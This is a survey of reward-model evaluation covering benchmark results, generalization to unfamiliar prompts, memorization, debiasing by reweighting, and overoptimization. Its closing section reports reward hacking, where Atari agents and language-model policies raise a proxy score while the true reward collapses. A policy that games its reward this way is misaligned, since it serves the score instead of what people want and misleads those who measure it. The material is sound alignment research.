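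Both of these reward models scored lower on RMB's safety comparisons than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model that scored 78.4% with no special training as a judge. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of safety comparisons, both reward models scored higher than the chat model, with 72.1% and 68.1% against its 66.0%.

### One model, five scores

A March 2026 comparison in *Beyond Length Scaling* shows how much the choice of test matters. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 is an ordinary scalar reward model, and Mix-GRM is a generative one that the researchers trained. PPE, the fifth benchmark, combines votes from a wide range of people with questions that have checkable answers.

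| Benchmark | Skywork 8B | Mix-GRM | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.9% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | 79.7% | 77.5% | 91.1% |
| RMB | 74.4% | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| RM-Bench | 72.4% | 82.7% | 93.8% |
| PPE | 61.7% | 64.8% | 76.4% |

The Skywork model's accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to little better than guessing, depending on the benchmark. It beats Mix-GRM on both versions of RewardBench but loses to it on every other benchmark tested.

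Differences of a few points between papers mean little, because the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, list this Skywork model at 71.8% on RewardBench 2, 66.6% on RMB and 64.7% on RM-Bench, each about eight points lower than in the March table. The format may explain the gap on RewardBench 2, which normally requires a choice among four responses, because the March figures are all pairwise. It can't explain the gap on RM-Bench, which consists entirely of pairs. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties in RewardBench 2 and uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases to develop its judges, so its averages aren't comparable with the official ones.

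### Matching a style to a request

Most benchmarks treat one response as simply better. In RMGAP, published in May 2026, Zhou and Li made the better response depend on the style a request calls for. They started with 3,371 prompts from existing datasets and ended with 1,097 instances. For each instance, language models from a pool of seven wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four and wrote a new prompt tailored to each. Adding two paraphrases of every new prompt gave 12 prompts per instance and 13,164 in total. Two language models checked the results, GPT-5.1 settled their disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%.

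Of the 24 reward models tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy.

| Domain | Pairwise accuracy | Right response ranked first of four |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.1% | 56.1% |
| Safety | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| Creative and other writing | 67.7% | 45.2% |
| Reasoning | 65.9% | 42.0% |
| Average | 69.97% | 49.16% |

The domain names are a little misleading. All the reasoning responses passed a correctness check, so the 65.9% measures only whether the model can match a style of explanation to a request. The safety prompts are all harmless, because refusals to harmful ones would have sounded alike. The 73.2% therefore does not measure whether the model recognizes harm.

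The 49% is well above the 34% that independent errors would give, so the errors cluster. Some clustering is unavoidable, however, because all three comparisons use the same score for the right response. If that score is too low, the model tends to get several comparisons wrong at once. Even a model that scored at random would rank the right response first 25% of the time, rather than the 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) that independent errors would give.

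Suppose the right response is better than three others by a fixed amount, and every score contains independent, normally distributed noise. A model with 70% pairwise accuracy would then rank the right response first about 47% of the time. Shared scores can therefore account for almost all the clustering, and a special group of hard cases need not add more than a couple of percentage points. Either way, when a developer uses best-of-n with four candidates, the model picks a wrong one about half the time.

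A different model, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen that ranked all four responses at once, had the top score for ranking the right response first, 49.27%. But it gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the much smaller Skywork model. Reward models with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much a trivial rewording changes their judgments.

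Language models wrote both RMGAP's responses and the prompts that define the right answers, so real users might find two of the four responses equally suitable. Zhou and Li also tested only English and five aspects of style, so the benchmark covers a small part of the ways people's preferences differ.

### Robots

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, as reward models for robots. Each model received an instruction and a video of a robot, then gave a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). The test used 2,831 videos covering 14 types of robot. The error is the average distance from the correct score, so lower is better. Always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common.

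Human evaluators had already scored the 1,000 recordings from the RoboArena project. Most of the other recordings came from successful demonstrations, so the researchers had to create failures by cutting a video short or changing the instruction that went with it. For example, a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure to "clean the pot on the stove". People then checked the score of every test example.

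The researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, 0.665, ahead of GPT-5 mini (0.691), GPT-5 (0.811) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.851). Errors varied greatly between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another, and Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.37 to 1.49. The models also did poorly on different recordings. On a set from Berkeley, Gemini 3 Pro was the best of all 22 models with an error of 0.40, while GPT-5's was 1.17. Even the researchers' model had an error of 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot in Tokyo.

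A developer who tests only on RoboArena could easily miss such a gap. When Lee and colleagues trained a smaller model without the artificial failures, its error on RoboArena stayed at about 0.80, but its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

These errors also affect how well robots learn. The researchers trained a robot arm to put a toy monkey on a towel, which it did in 5% of attempts before this training. Its success rate rose to 75% when a person supplied the rewards, 50% when the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model supplied them, and only 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so only the large differences are reliable.

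### What a high average hides

Averages across domains hide the same kind of unevenness in language. Claude Opus 4 and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B both average 76.5% on *RewardBench 2*, but Claude is better on factual accuracy (82.7% to 74.1%) and worse on safety (89.5% to 96.4%). Which one is preferable depends on the job. An equal-weight average counts failing to notice a broken letter constraint as heavily as failing to notice a poison recipe.

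Combining categories into one score can hide a complete failure in one of them. RM-Bench's safety score covers harmful and harmless requests, weighted by the number of each. A reward model that always preferred refusals would be right on all 284 harmful requests and wrong on all 157 harmless ones, but would still score 64% on safety.

Changes in accuracy on different kinds of comparisons can also cancel out in the overall score. *Patterning in Practice* reweighted a reward model's training data to reduce the model's bias towards elaborate answers. Overall RM-Bench accuracy went from 66.9% to 66.4%, but accuracy rose by 14 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 14 on Easy ones. The model also became much worse at rewarding real answers to harmless requests that sound alarming.

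Small tests also cannot detect rare errors. Even a perfect score on the 450 safety prompts of *RewardBench 2* would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as about 0.7% on prompts of the same kind, and it would set no limit on the error rate for other kinds of prompt.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

Reward models can't score perfectly on tests that use people's votes, because people disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* cites agreement of about 63% between annotators on a well-known Anthropic dataset, which puts the highest possible accuracy for predicting individual votes somewhere between 63% and 75%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 70.6% on the part of PPE that uses human votes, but we can't tell from the score alone whether that is mediocre or close to the best possible.

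The highest accuracy a reward model can reach also differs between domains, because annotators agree more in some than in others. In the MultiPref dataset, annotators were fully consistent about harmlessness in 87% of examples, but when they judged overall quality, at least two of them preferred different responses in 46%. A reward model that matches 75% of individual votes would therefore be poor at judging harmlessness but possibly excellent at judging overall quality.

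Benchmarks with objective answers avoid this ceiling by leaving out contested questions. *RewardBench 2*, for example, excludes safety items from areas where users might disagree about what a model should do. Its 96.9% on safety is high, but it measures accuracy only on clear cases.

### Domains without a good test

Long tasks are the most obvious gap, since developers increasingly train AI systems to work for hours on their own. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) is the first benchmark designed to test reward models on the long reports that research agents write. It includes 160 pairs of reports, 138 sets of three, and some sets of four. Most open models can't process more than two of these reports at once, so the researchers had to use proprietary models for the larger sets. With 160 pairs, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of nearly seven points either way. The benchmark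 also tests only the finished report, and a good report can come from a process that nobody would approve of. An earlier benchmark, AgentRewardBench, covers the steps that web agents take, but browsing the web is only one kind of long task.

RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and RMGAP also have no separate categories for professional advice in medicine, law or finance. *LegalRewardBench* (October 2026) noted that an earlier legal benchmark had used only language models to label its answers, and that law still lacked a human-verified test. Human checking is especially important in law because a confident error can easily fool a non-specialist, and perhaps a language model too.

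Reward models have been tested on creative writing, but RMGAP's test measures only whether a piece has the requested style. Readers disagree about whether a story is good, so a test of story quality would face the ceiling described above.

There are many safety tests, but those in RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench cover single exchanges, and mostly concern whether to refuse a request. A reward model can score 97% on them without being tested on any case where an agent deletes a customer's database partway through an otherwise helpful task.

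## What happens to accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses?

A reward model's accuracy usually falls on unfamiliar prompts and responses. The size of the drop is hard to predict from how unfamiliar the material looks, because it depends largely on whether the features the model learned to score, such as length or fluency, still correlate with what people want. For tasks that no benchmark covers, a developer has to assume that the model's accuracy carries over from tasks where someone has measured it.

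### Translated prompts and translated responses

In their 2023 translation experiment, LeVine and colleagues used a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a collection of summary pairs in which people had marked the better summary. The prompt is the text to summarize, and the responses are the two summaries. The table averages the results for French, Spanish and German.

| Prompt | Responses | Pairwise accuracy | Expected calibration error |
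|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The reward model's accuracy fell from 22.3 points above guessing to 14.4 when both the prompts and the responses were in another language. Most of that drop came from the change in the responses.

One likely reason is that the two summaries share a prompt. An unfamiliar prompt changes the ranking only if it shifts the two scores by different amounts, and it won't do that if the model mostly ignores the prompt when scoring each summary. A second experiment by LeVine and colleagues fits this explanation. They inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, raising the probability to create larger shifts. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. If the model can still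 rank summaries without a readable original, it can't be relying heavily on whether each summary is faithful to that original.

The model was also badly overconfident on translated responses. Its accuracy was almost seven points lower than on the English originals, but its average confidence barely changed, from about 87% to 86%. These confidence figures are the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals average confidence if the model was overconfident at every level of confidence.

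Lightly scrambling the responses also lowered accuracy faster than confidence. Under heavy scrambling, confidence dropped too, and the model was better calibrated on near-gibberish than on ordinary English. Its confidence was therefore most misleading just outside the training data, on text that still looked almost normal. Translating the responses had roughly the same effect as giving each word a 15% chance of being altered. LeVine and colleagues suspect that the underlying language model had already learned links between the languages in pretraining. A developer who discarded low-confidence scores would remove the gibberish but keep many of the misranked French summaries.

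The experiment covers one small model and one dataset of summaries. Machine translation may itself have made good summaries harder to tell from bad ones, and the researchers acknowledge that the original human choice may no longer be right after heavy scrambling.

### From Python to US history

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied a much wider range of shifts. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a few hundred comparisons from one source and tested it on comparisons from another, repeating this for 69 combinations. In most of the test pairs, one response clearly follows the instruction and the other clearly doesn't, so disagreement among raters has little effect on the results.

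The researchers call shifts that change the subject, difficulty, language or format "extreme". The model did well on many of them. After training on Python exercises, it picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time (90% according to an appendix). After training on easy pattern puzzles, it was right on 75% of much harder ones.

Other shifts are designed to expose a particular mistake. One test asks for an incorrect answer, so the reward model should prefer the response that gets the facts wrong. Another offers the responder $100 or a free personal trainer for disobeying the instruction. Reward models that generalize well to a subject far from their training data can fail these tests badly.

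| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Python exercises | US history questions | 84% |
| Python exercises | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% |
| Python exercises | Requests for an incorrect answer | 42% |
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 46% |
| US history questions | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13% |
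| Pattern puzzles | A test for pandering to the user | 94% |

When the researchers trained the model on examples of the same kind as the test, it scored about 92% or more in every row, so the low scores don't reflect a lack of ability. The training comparisons did not determine what the model should score. A correct program and a correct answer about the Civil War both follow an instruction, but they also resemble the competent, helpful text that is common on the internet. A model that scores that resemblance will do well on both subjects but fail when someone asks for a wrong answer, because it will give a higher score to the competent-looking response, which disobeys the instruction.

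Clymer and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation by comparing the reward model with a much cruder rule, which picks whichever response has the lower perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model). The rule involves no training on preferences. The reward model tended to do well on the tests where the rule did well (a correlation of 0.7). Across all the tests, the reward model agreed with the rule on 70% of pairs and with the correct answer on 66%.

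Perplexity may not be the feature the models learn. If it were, models trained on data where the crude rule works best should rely on it most afterwards, but the correlation was only 0.2. The researchers suggest instead that the easiest features to learn during fine-tuning are those common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable or helpful persona, though they describe their evidence for this as weak.

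Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones. They also shared more of their mistakes with the perplexity rule. The comparison covered only models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters.

For most shifts that the researchers tried, replacing just 6 of 650 training comparisons with examples from the test domain completely changed how the model generalized. A bias toward short responses was harder to correct. A model trained on pairs in which the shorter response was better kept choosing short responses even when 10% of its training pairs showed the opposite. A few added examples are therefore enough only when the developer already knows which mistake to look for, and even then some shortcuts persist.

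### A benchmark of hard cases

Clymer and colleagues selected 15 difficult shifts from the 69 as a benchmark, nine extreme and six probing. They tested seven ways of adapting the model. The best, mass mean shift, finds a direction in the network's internal activations that separates good responses from bad ones, without changing the network. It still scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

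The researchers picked shifts that models handle badly, so 6 in 15 does not estimate how often reward models fail on unfamiliar tasks. At least one of the failures may also be partly due to the labels. Judging by the published scores, the six include predicting which comment on a Reddit debate forum got more upvotes, and a student who checked a sample of those labels agreed with only 14 of 23.

The benchmark results also show that a training method with higher accuracy on familiar data can transfer worse to unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained and tested on the same kind of data, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 94% accuracy and mass mean shift 86%. For transfer, they measured each method's gain over the perplexity rule as a share of what the model was capable of, a measure with a maximum of roughly 48%. Mass mean shift gained 12% and ordinary fine-tuning gained 4%.

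### Scalar and implicit reward models under shift

Accuracy also depends on the type of reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared scalar reward models with the implicit rewards of DPO-trained policies. They trained both kinds on the same comparisons, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets.

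On familiar data, the two models were about equally accurate, with the scalar model ahead in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data, the scalar model was ahead in more than 90%. The difference in accuracy averaged 3% and was at most 7%.

Lin and colleagues then tested the two kinds of shift separately. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For response shift, they kept the original prompts but had a Llama 3 model write new responses and GPT-4 choose the better one in each pair. The implicit reward was less accurate in both cases.

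An implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so it depends on how well the policy models the text as well as on how good the text is. The policy can model unfamiliar text poorly, which can make the reward less accurate. Lin and colleagues offer a version of this explanation but don't test it directly.

They tested whether the difference affects training by using each reward model to choose between fresh responses for two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter policy. Before those rounds, the policy beat GPT-4 on 10.1% of a standard set of instructions, after an adjustment for length. Afterwards, it won 13.9% with the scalar reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. So a loss of a few points of accuracy on unfamiliar data can remove most of the benefit of extra training, at least for a small policy. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but the scalar model also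 outperformed an implicit reward on Zhou and Li's 2026 benchmark of styles.

### Which training pairs reward models memorize

Much of the 2023 and 2024 evidence compares accuracy before and after a shift. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked inside the training data to find out what a reward model takes from it. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is the difference that including a particular pair in the training data makes to the model's prediction on that pair:

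memorization = E[ P(chosen preferred) | pair in training data ] − E[ P(chosen preferred) | pair held out ]

E is the average over many training runs. Suppose reward models trained on a certain pair give the chosen response a 90% probability on average, and models that never saw the pair give it 40%. The pair's memorization score is 0.5, which means the models get it right only by having seen it. For another pair, the averages might be 95% with training on it and 92% without. Its memorization score is just 0.03, because general rules are enough to get it right. A pair that models get wrong in both cases can also have a low score, so the researchers also examined the two averages separately.

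To measure accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model separately on 25 subsets of each dataset. Each comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from the other 5. They kept all of a user's comparisons together, so a model that hadn't trained on one comparison hadn't trained on any others from that user.

They did this for two datasets, PRISM and the English part of COMMUNITY. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from roughly 1,400 people in 38 countries. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and people rated the responses from 1 to 100. The English part of COMMUNITY has about 137,000 pairs from some 770 people in India and the United States, and a single Llama model wrote all the responses.

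The researchers looked for what memorized pairs had in common. They described each response with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it was a refusal, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They then trained a small network to use the differences between two responses to predict how well the reward models would do on the pair. For pairs in the training data, the features accounted for 56% of the variation in performance on PRISM and 63% on COMMUNITY, compared with 52% and 38% for held-out pairs.

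The reward models did most of their memorizing on easy pairs, where people had a strong preference. Preference strength strongly predicted performance on training pairs but was a much weaker predictor on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues think a good reward model should do the opposite, handling obvious cases with general rules and memorizing the subtle or disputed ones. They attribute the pattern to the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling, though more and more slowly, as the score gap on a correctly ranked pair widens. Widening the gap on an easy pair is a safe way to lower the loss, but it does little for accuracy on new pairs. In PRISM, the researchers also built preference strength into the training objective, which could explain part of the effect there. However, the reward models in COMMUNITY showed the same pattern without that information.

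In PRISM, the best predictor of memorization was which language model had written each response. The reward models did not receive this information, but language models have recognizable styles. The reward models consistently scored some of the 21 language models above others, in nearly the same order as people did. This is a reasonable way to guess preferences in PRISM, because a generally better model usually writes the better response. But accuracy dropped sharply on held-out pairs where people preferred the response from the usually weaker model.

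The shortcut of recognizing which model writes better responses doesn't help in reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, where one policy writes all the responses. In PRISM, the reward models did noticeably worse on pairs whose two responses came from the same language model, and the effect was especially large for training pairs. A benchmark that mixes responses from many models can therefore overstate a reward model's accuracy in use.

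COMMUNITY has only one author, and there the reward models picked up something about the users instead. They were much less accurate on held-out pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's makers added to reach people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorized traces of how the data was collected. But education and recruitment wave overlap so closely that the data can't rule out that accuracy fell because these users prefer different responses and are a minority in the dataset.

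On pairs they hadn't seen, the reward models relied on simple rules. They were more accurate when the preferred response was longer and more complex, or did what the user asked, and less accurate when it was short or a refusal. Training a model on one of these exceptions corrected its error on that exception. In many of the most heavily memorized pairs in PRISM, people had chosen a very brief response, sometimes a single word.

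So a reward model can appear to have learned when brevity is better even though it has only memorized specific examples. When a new example calls for a short response, the model still scores the longer one higher. Signs of sycophancy, by contrast, contributed little to the models' performance either way. Accuracy on politically charged questions was moderate whether or not the pair was in the training data, probably because different users want different answers.

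These were weak reward models with 1 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately trained them for three passes over the data, although accuracy on new pairs peaked after one. By the end, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results on PRISM, with slightly more memorization and hardly any gain in accuracy on new pairs. Reward models with tens of billions of parameters could behave differently. The findings also show only which features correlate with memorization. To test whether the reward models actually compute with those features, researchers would have to intervene on the models' internal representations.

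### Same accuracy, different scores

Shortcuts explain why one reward model loses accuracy on unfamiliar data. They also explain why two reward models with equal accuracy can lose very different amounts, as a simple example shows. Suppose model A judges substance correctly on 40% of pairs and goes by length on the rest, where length happens to give the right answer 80% of the time. Model B judges substance correctly on 70% and goes by formatting on the rest, where it is right 60% of the time. On familiar data their accuracies are identical:

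A: 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.88

B: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88

If both models are then used in a domain where people want short, plain answers, each shortcut is right only 30% of the time. A's accuracy is now 58% and B's is 79%, although neither model has changed. A test on the familiar data would have revealed this difference only if it separated substance from style.

Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, found this kind of divergence in practice. They call reward models underspecified, meaning that the training data fits many different ways of scoring. Reward models that performed about equally well on familiar data gave very different scores to a policy's outputs. The random seed used in pretraining, before any training on human preferences, had a large influence on the final policy. Seeds carry no information about what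 people want, so at least some of that influence is accidental.

Disagreement between reward models matters more when someone selects outputs by their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even best-of-n sampling favors responses on which reward models are more likely to disagree. The highest-scoring of many candidates is often a good response that the model also happens to overrate, and a second model with different errors won't overrate the same one. Their longer 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding?*, adds that training a policy on one reward model can fail to improve its score from another trained on the same data.

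Comparing reward models reveals where they disagree, but Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that all the models shared. Combining several models into an ensemble didn't remove these errors. If most training pairs favor longer responses, every model trained on them can learn to score longer responses higher, whatever its random seed.

### Taking a shortcut out of the training data

If a reward model learns the shortcut from its training data, a developer can try to change the data. Wang and colleagues did this in *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) by giving some comparisons more weight and others less. The model gained 14 points on Hard comparisons and lost 14 on Easy ones, but how these changes came about is more informative than the overall result.

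They first trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 74,508 pairs from Skywork. Then they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and checked how well each one did on every training pair and on each part of RM-Bench. If versions that fit a certain training pair better also do better on Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should help on Hard comparisons. The quantity they compute, called a susceptibility, is a covariance across the sampled versions:

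susceptibility of benchmark split i to pair z = − Cov( loss on split i, loss on pair z − average training loss )

A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should reduce the loss on that part of the benchmark. The researchers wanted a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower loss on Normal and Hard ones, so they solved for the smallest reweighting that would produce those changes. About 5% of pairs received a negative weight. The researchers swapped the labels on those pairs and trained the model to prefer the response originally marked as worse.

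The table gives accuracy before and after retraining, averaged over five runs. In Normal comparisons, both responses have the same style.

| RM-Bench category | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
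| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

For chat, the method worked as intended. Accuracy on Easy and Hard comparisons became almost equal, so the model no longer gained or lost much from style. But its accuracy on Normal comparisons hardly changed, which suggests that it didn't judge substance any better. The results for code were worse. With style held equal, the original model was right on only 52.2% of coding pairs, barely better than guessing, and most of its apparent skill on Easy pairs came from style. Reweighting didn't change that, and the style bias remained.

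The correction for length went too far on harmless requests, where the right response is a real answer and usually much longer than a refusal. A model that has come to favor shorter responses scores refusals too highly. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop in accuracy to 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favor of an answer at least twice as long. The correction had given those pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and had swapped the labels on more than a quarter of them, which taught the model that refusing was better. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop on Easy comparisons in this category shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the overall gain on Hard comparisons stayed at about 14 points.

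This result links a specific failure to specific data. It also shows how one preference can depend on another. Length is a bad reason to prefer an answer, but in this dataset longer answers also tended to be more willing to help, so a crude correction for length weakened the preference for willingness to help. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting the data by length alone, which overcorrected even more.

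They then set separate targets for each category. This almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on harmless requests, with a drop of 1.7 points on Easy comparisons. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points, though the gain on Hard comparisons was smaller than with the simpler target, at 10.2 points. But the method required swapping the labels of 18% of pairs, and accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell from 77.4% to 73.1%, compared with 76.0% under the simpler target.

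Those declines deserve more attention than the gains. The researchers used RM-Bench to compute the weights, so improvement on it doesn't show how the model would do on a bias or domain they hadn't targeted. Accuracy fell with both targets on *RewardBench 2*, which is a more independent check, although the researchers did consult it when choosing their settings.

The weights also carried over unevenly to other models. Reusing them without recalculation raised accuracy on Hard comparisons by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter one, but only 2.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A developer using a different model family might have to repeat the calculation, which took about 2,000 hours of computing time on B200 chips. A method called SteerRM needs less computation. It leaves training unchanged and suppresses internal features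 linked to formatting when the model scores a response. Its best reported gains on Hard comparisons are 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 points when its developers used RM-Bench itself to find the features.

More and better data appears to help in a way that reweighting didn't. Skywork's later models also do much better than its earlier ones on Normal comparisons, so they must have become better at judging substance as well as less reliant on style. But the later series still uses some shortcuts. Wang and colleagues cite Fein and colleagues (2026), who tested five reward models, including some from the newer Skywork series, and found persistent biases involving length, position, expressions of uncertainty, sycophancy and the style of particular language models.

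## What happens when an AI system is optimized against a reward model?

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both favor the responses with the highest scores, including those that the reward model overrates. Optimization therefore causes distribution shift. As it continues, the policy writes more responses unlike any that annotators compared, and the reward model overrates a larger share of them.

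Reward hacking happens when a policy gains reward in ways that don't serve what people want. Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's scores still rise but the true reward falls.

### How selection picks out errors

Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Its pairwise accuracy is then 75%. If the system returns the highest-scoring of 16 responses, that response's score is on average 2.5 standard deviations of the true reward above a typical response's score. Its true reward is only 1.25 standard deviations higher, because half of the gain in score comes from random error.

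Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

expected true gain = gain in score × Var(true reward) / ( Var(true reward) + Var(error) )

Under this rule, harder selection still raises the true reward, though by less than the scores indicate. The rule applies when error is normally distributed or confined to a narrow range, but it can fail when error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common.

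The true reward falls when the reward model's errors are concentrated in the kinds of response that optimization favors. If a reward model scores long answers highly, for example, optimization can lengthen answers past the point where length is a sign of quality. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

A reward model's errors can be almost invisible in a benchmark. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad but gets a higher score than any good response. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain a bad response, so pairwise accuracy hardly changes. But picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses returns a bad one 1.6% of the time, and picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 returns a bad one 63% of the time.

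The true reward doesn't always decline under optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an analysis of best-of-n and similar methods by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) that found four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The pattern depends on where the reward model's errors lie.

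### Atari games with a frozen reward model

An early demonstration used video games, where the true reward is the score. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. Instead, an annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model used up to 6,800 of these comparisons to learn which situations on the screen to reward. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more points, so human mistakes and disagreements played no part.

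Normally, the agent and the reward model learned together while the annotator compared clips of the agent's latest play. The researchers then froze the finished reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than normally trained agents in any game, even though a finished reward model should make the game easier to learn. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where its score from the reward model rose dramatically while its game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues used this result to illustrate how an agent can exploit a reward model.

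The same reward model had already guided one agent to good play, but the new agent probably reached situations that the first never had, on which the reward model had received no feedback. When feedback continued during training, the annotator could mark an exploit as bad as soon as it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only after feedback stopped. Game scores sometimes dropped temporarily while feedback continued, especially when the labels contained errors.

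Fresh human feedback also had problems. In *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*, agents trained on human comparisons did clearly worse than agents trained on comparisons made by the program. The human annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They may have meant to encourage exploration, but they taught the reward model to give the movement itself a high score, and the agent got stuck repeating it.

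### The shape of the decline

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Human comparisons would have cost too much, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and set aside 10,000 for testing. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000 pairs, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

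They expressed the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the reference policy. The gold score starts at zero, and the curves that fit best were

best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is how fast the true reward rises at first, and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues attribute a lower α mainly to random error, as in the example with 16 responses, and β mainly to unfamiliar responses. The second formula is unreliable very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

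For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, it would peak at 1.25 when the KL divergence was 6.25, and return to zero when the divergence was 25. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α were 1 and β were 0.4, it would peak at 1.8 when the divergence was about 20. These values are only illustrative, but a developer who knows α and β can use the formulas to work out in advance where to stop.

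The divergence for best-of-n has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking all the reference policy's responses by score, with u as the share of responses that a given response beats. A single random response is equally likely to have any u from 0 to 1. For the best of n responses, u has the probability density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-n responses gives the formula. The result is exact if no two responses have the same score, and otherwise an upper limit.

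| Candidates (n) | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model, so choosing by a meaningless score moves the policy just as far from the reference as choosing by an accurate one. The divergence also grows very slowly with the number of candidates. In the example above, the gain peaks at about 1,400 candidates, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n therefore limits the damage in practice because sampling takes so much compute.

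Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. It still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000, which makes it more credible than a formula checked only against the data used to choose it.

Reinforcement learning does not slow divergence in this way. Each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and in these experiments divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

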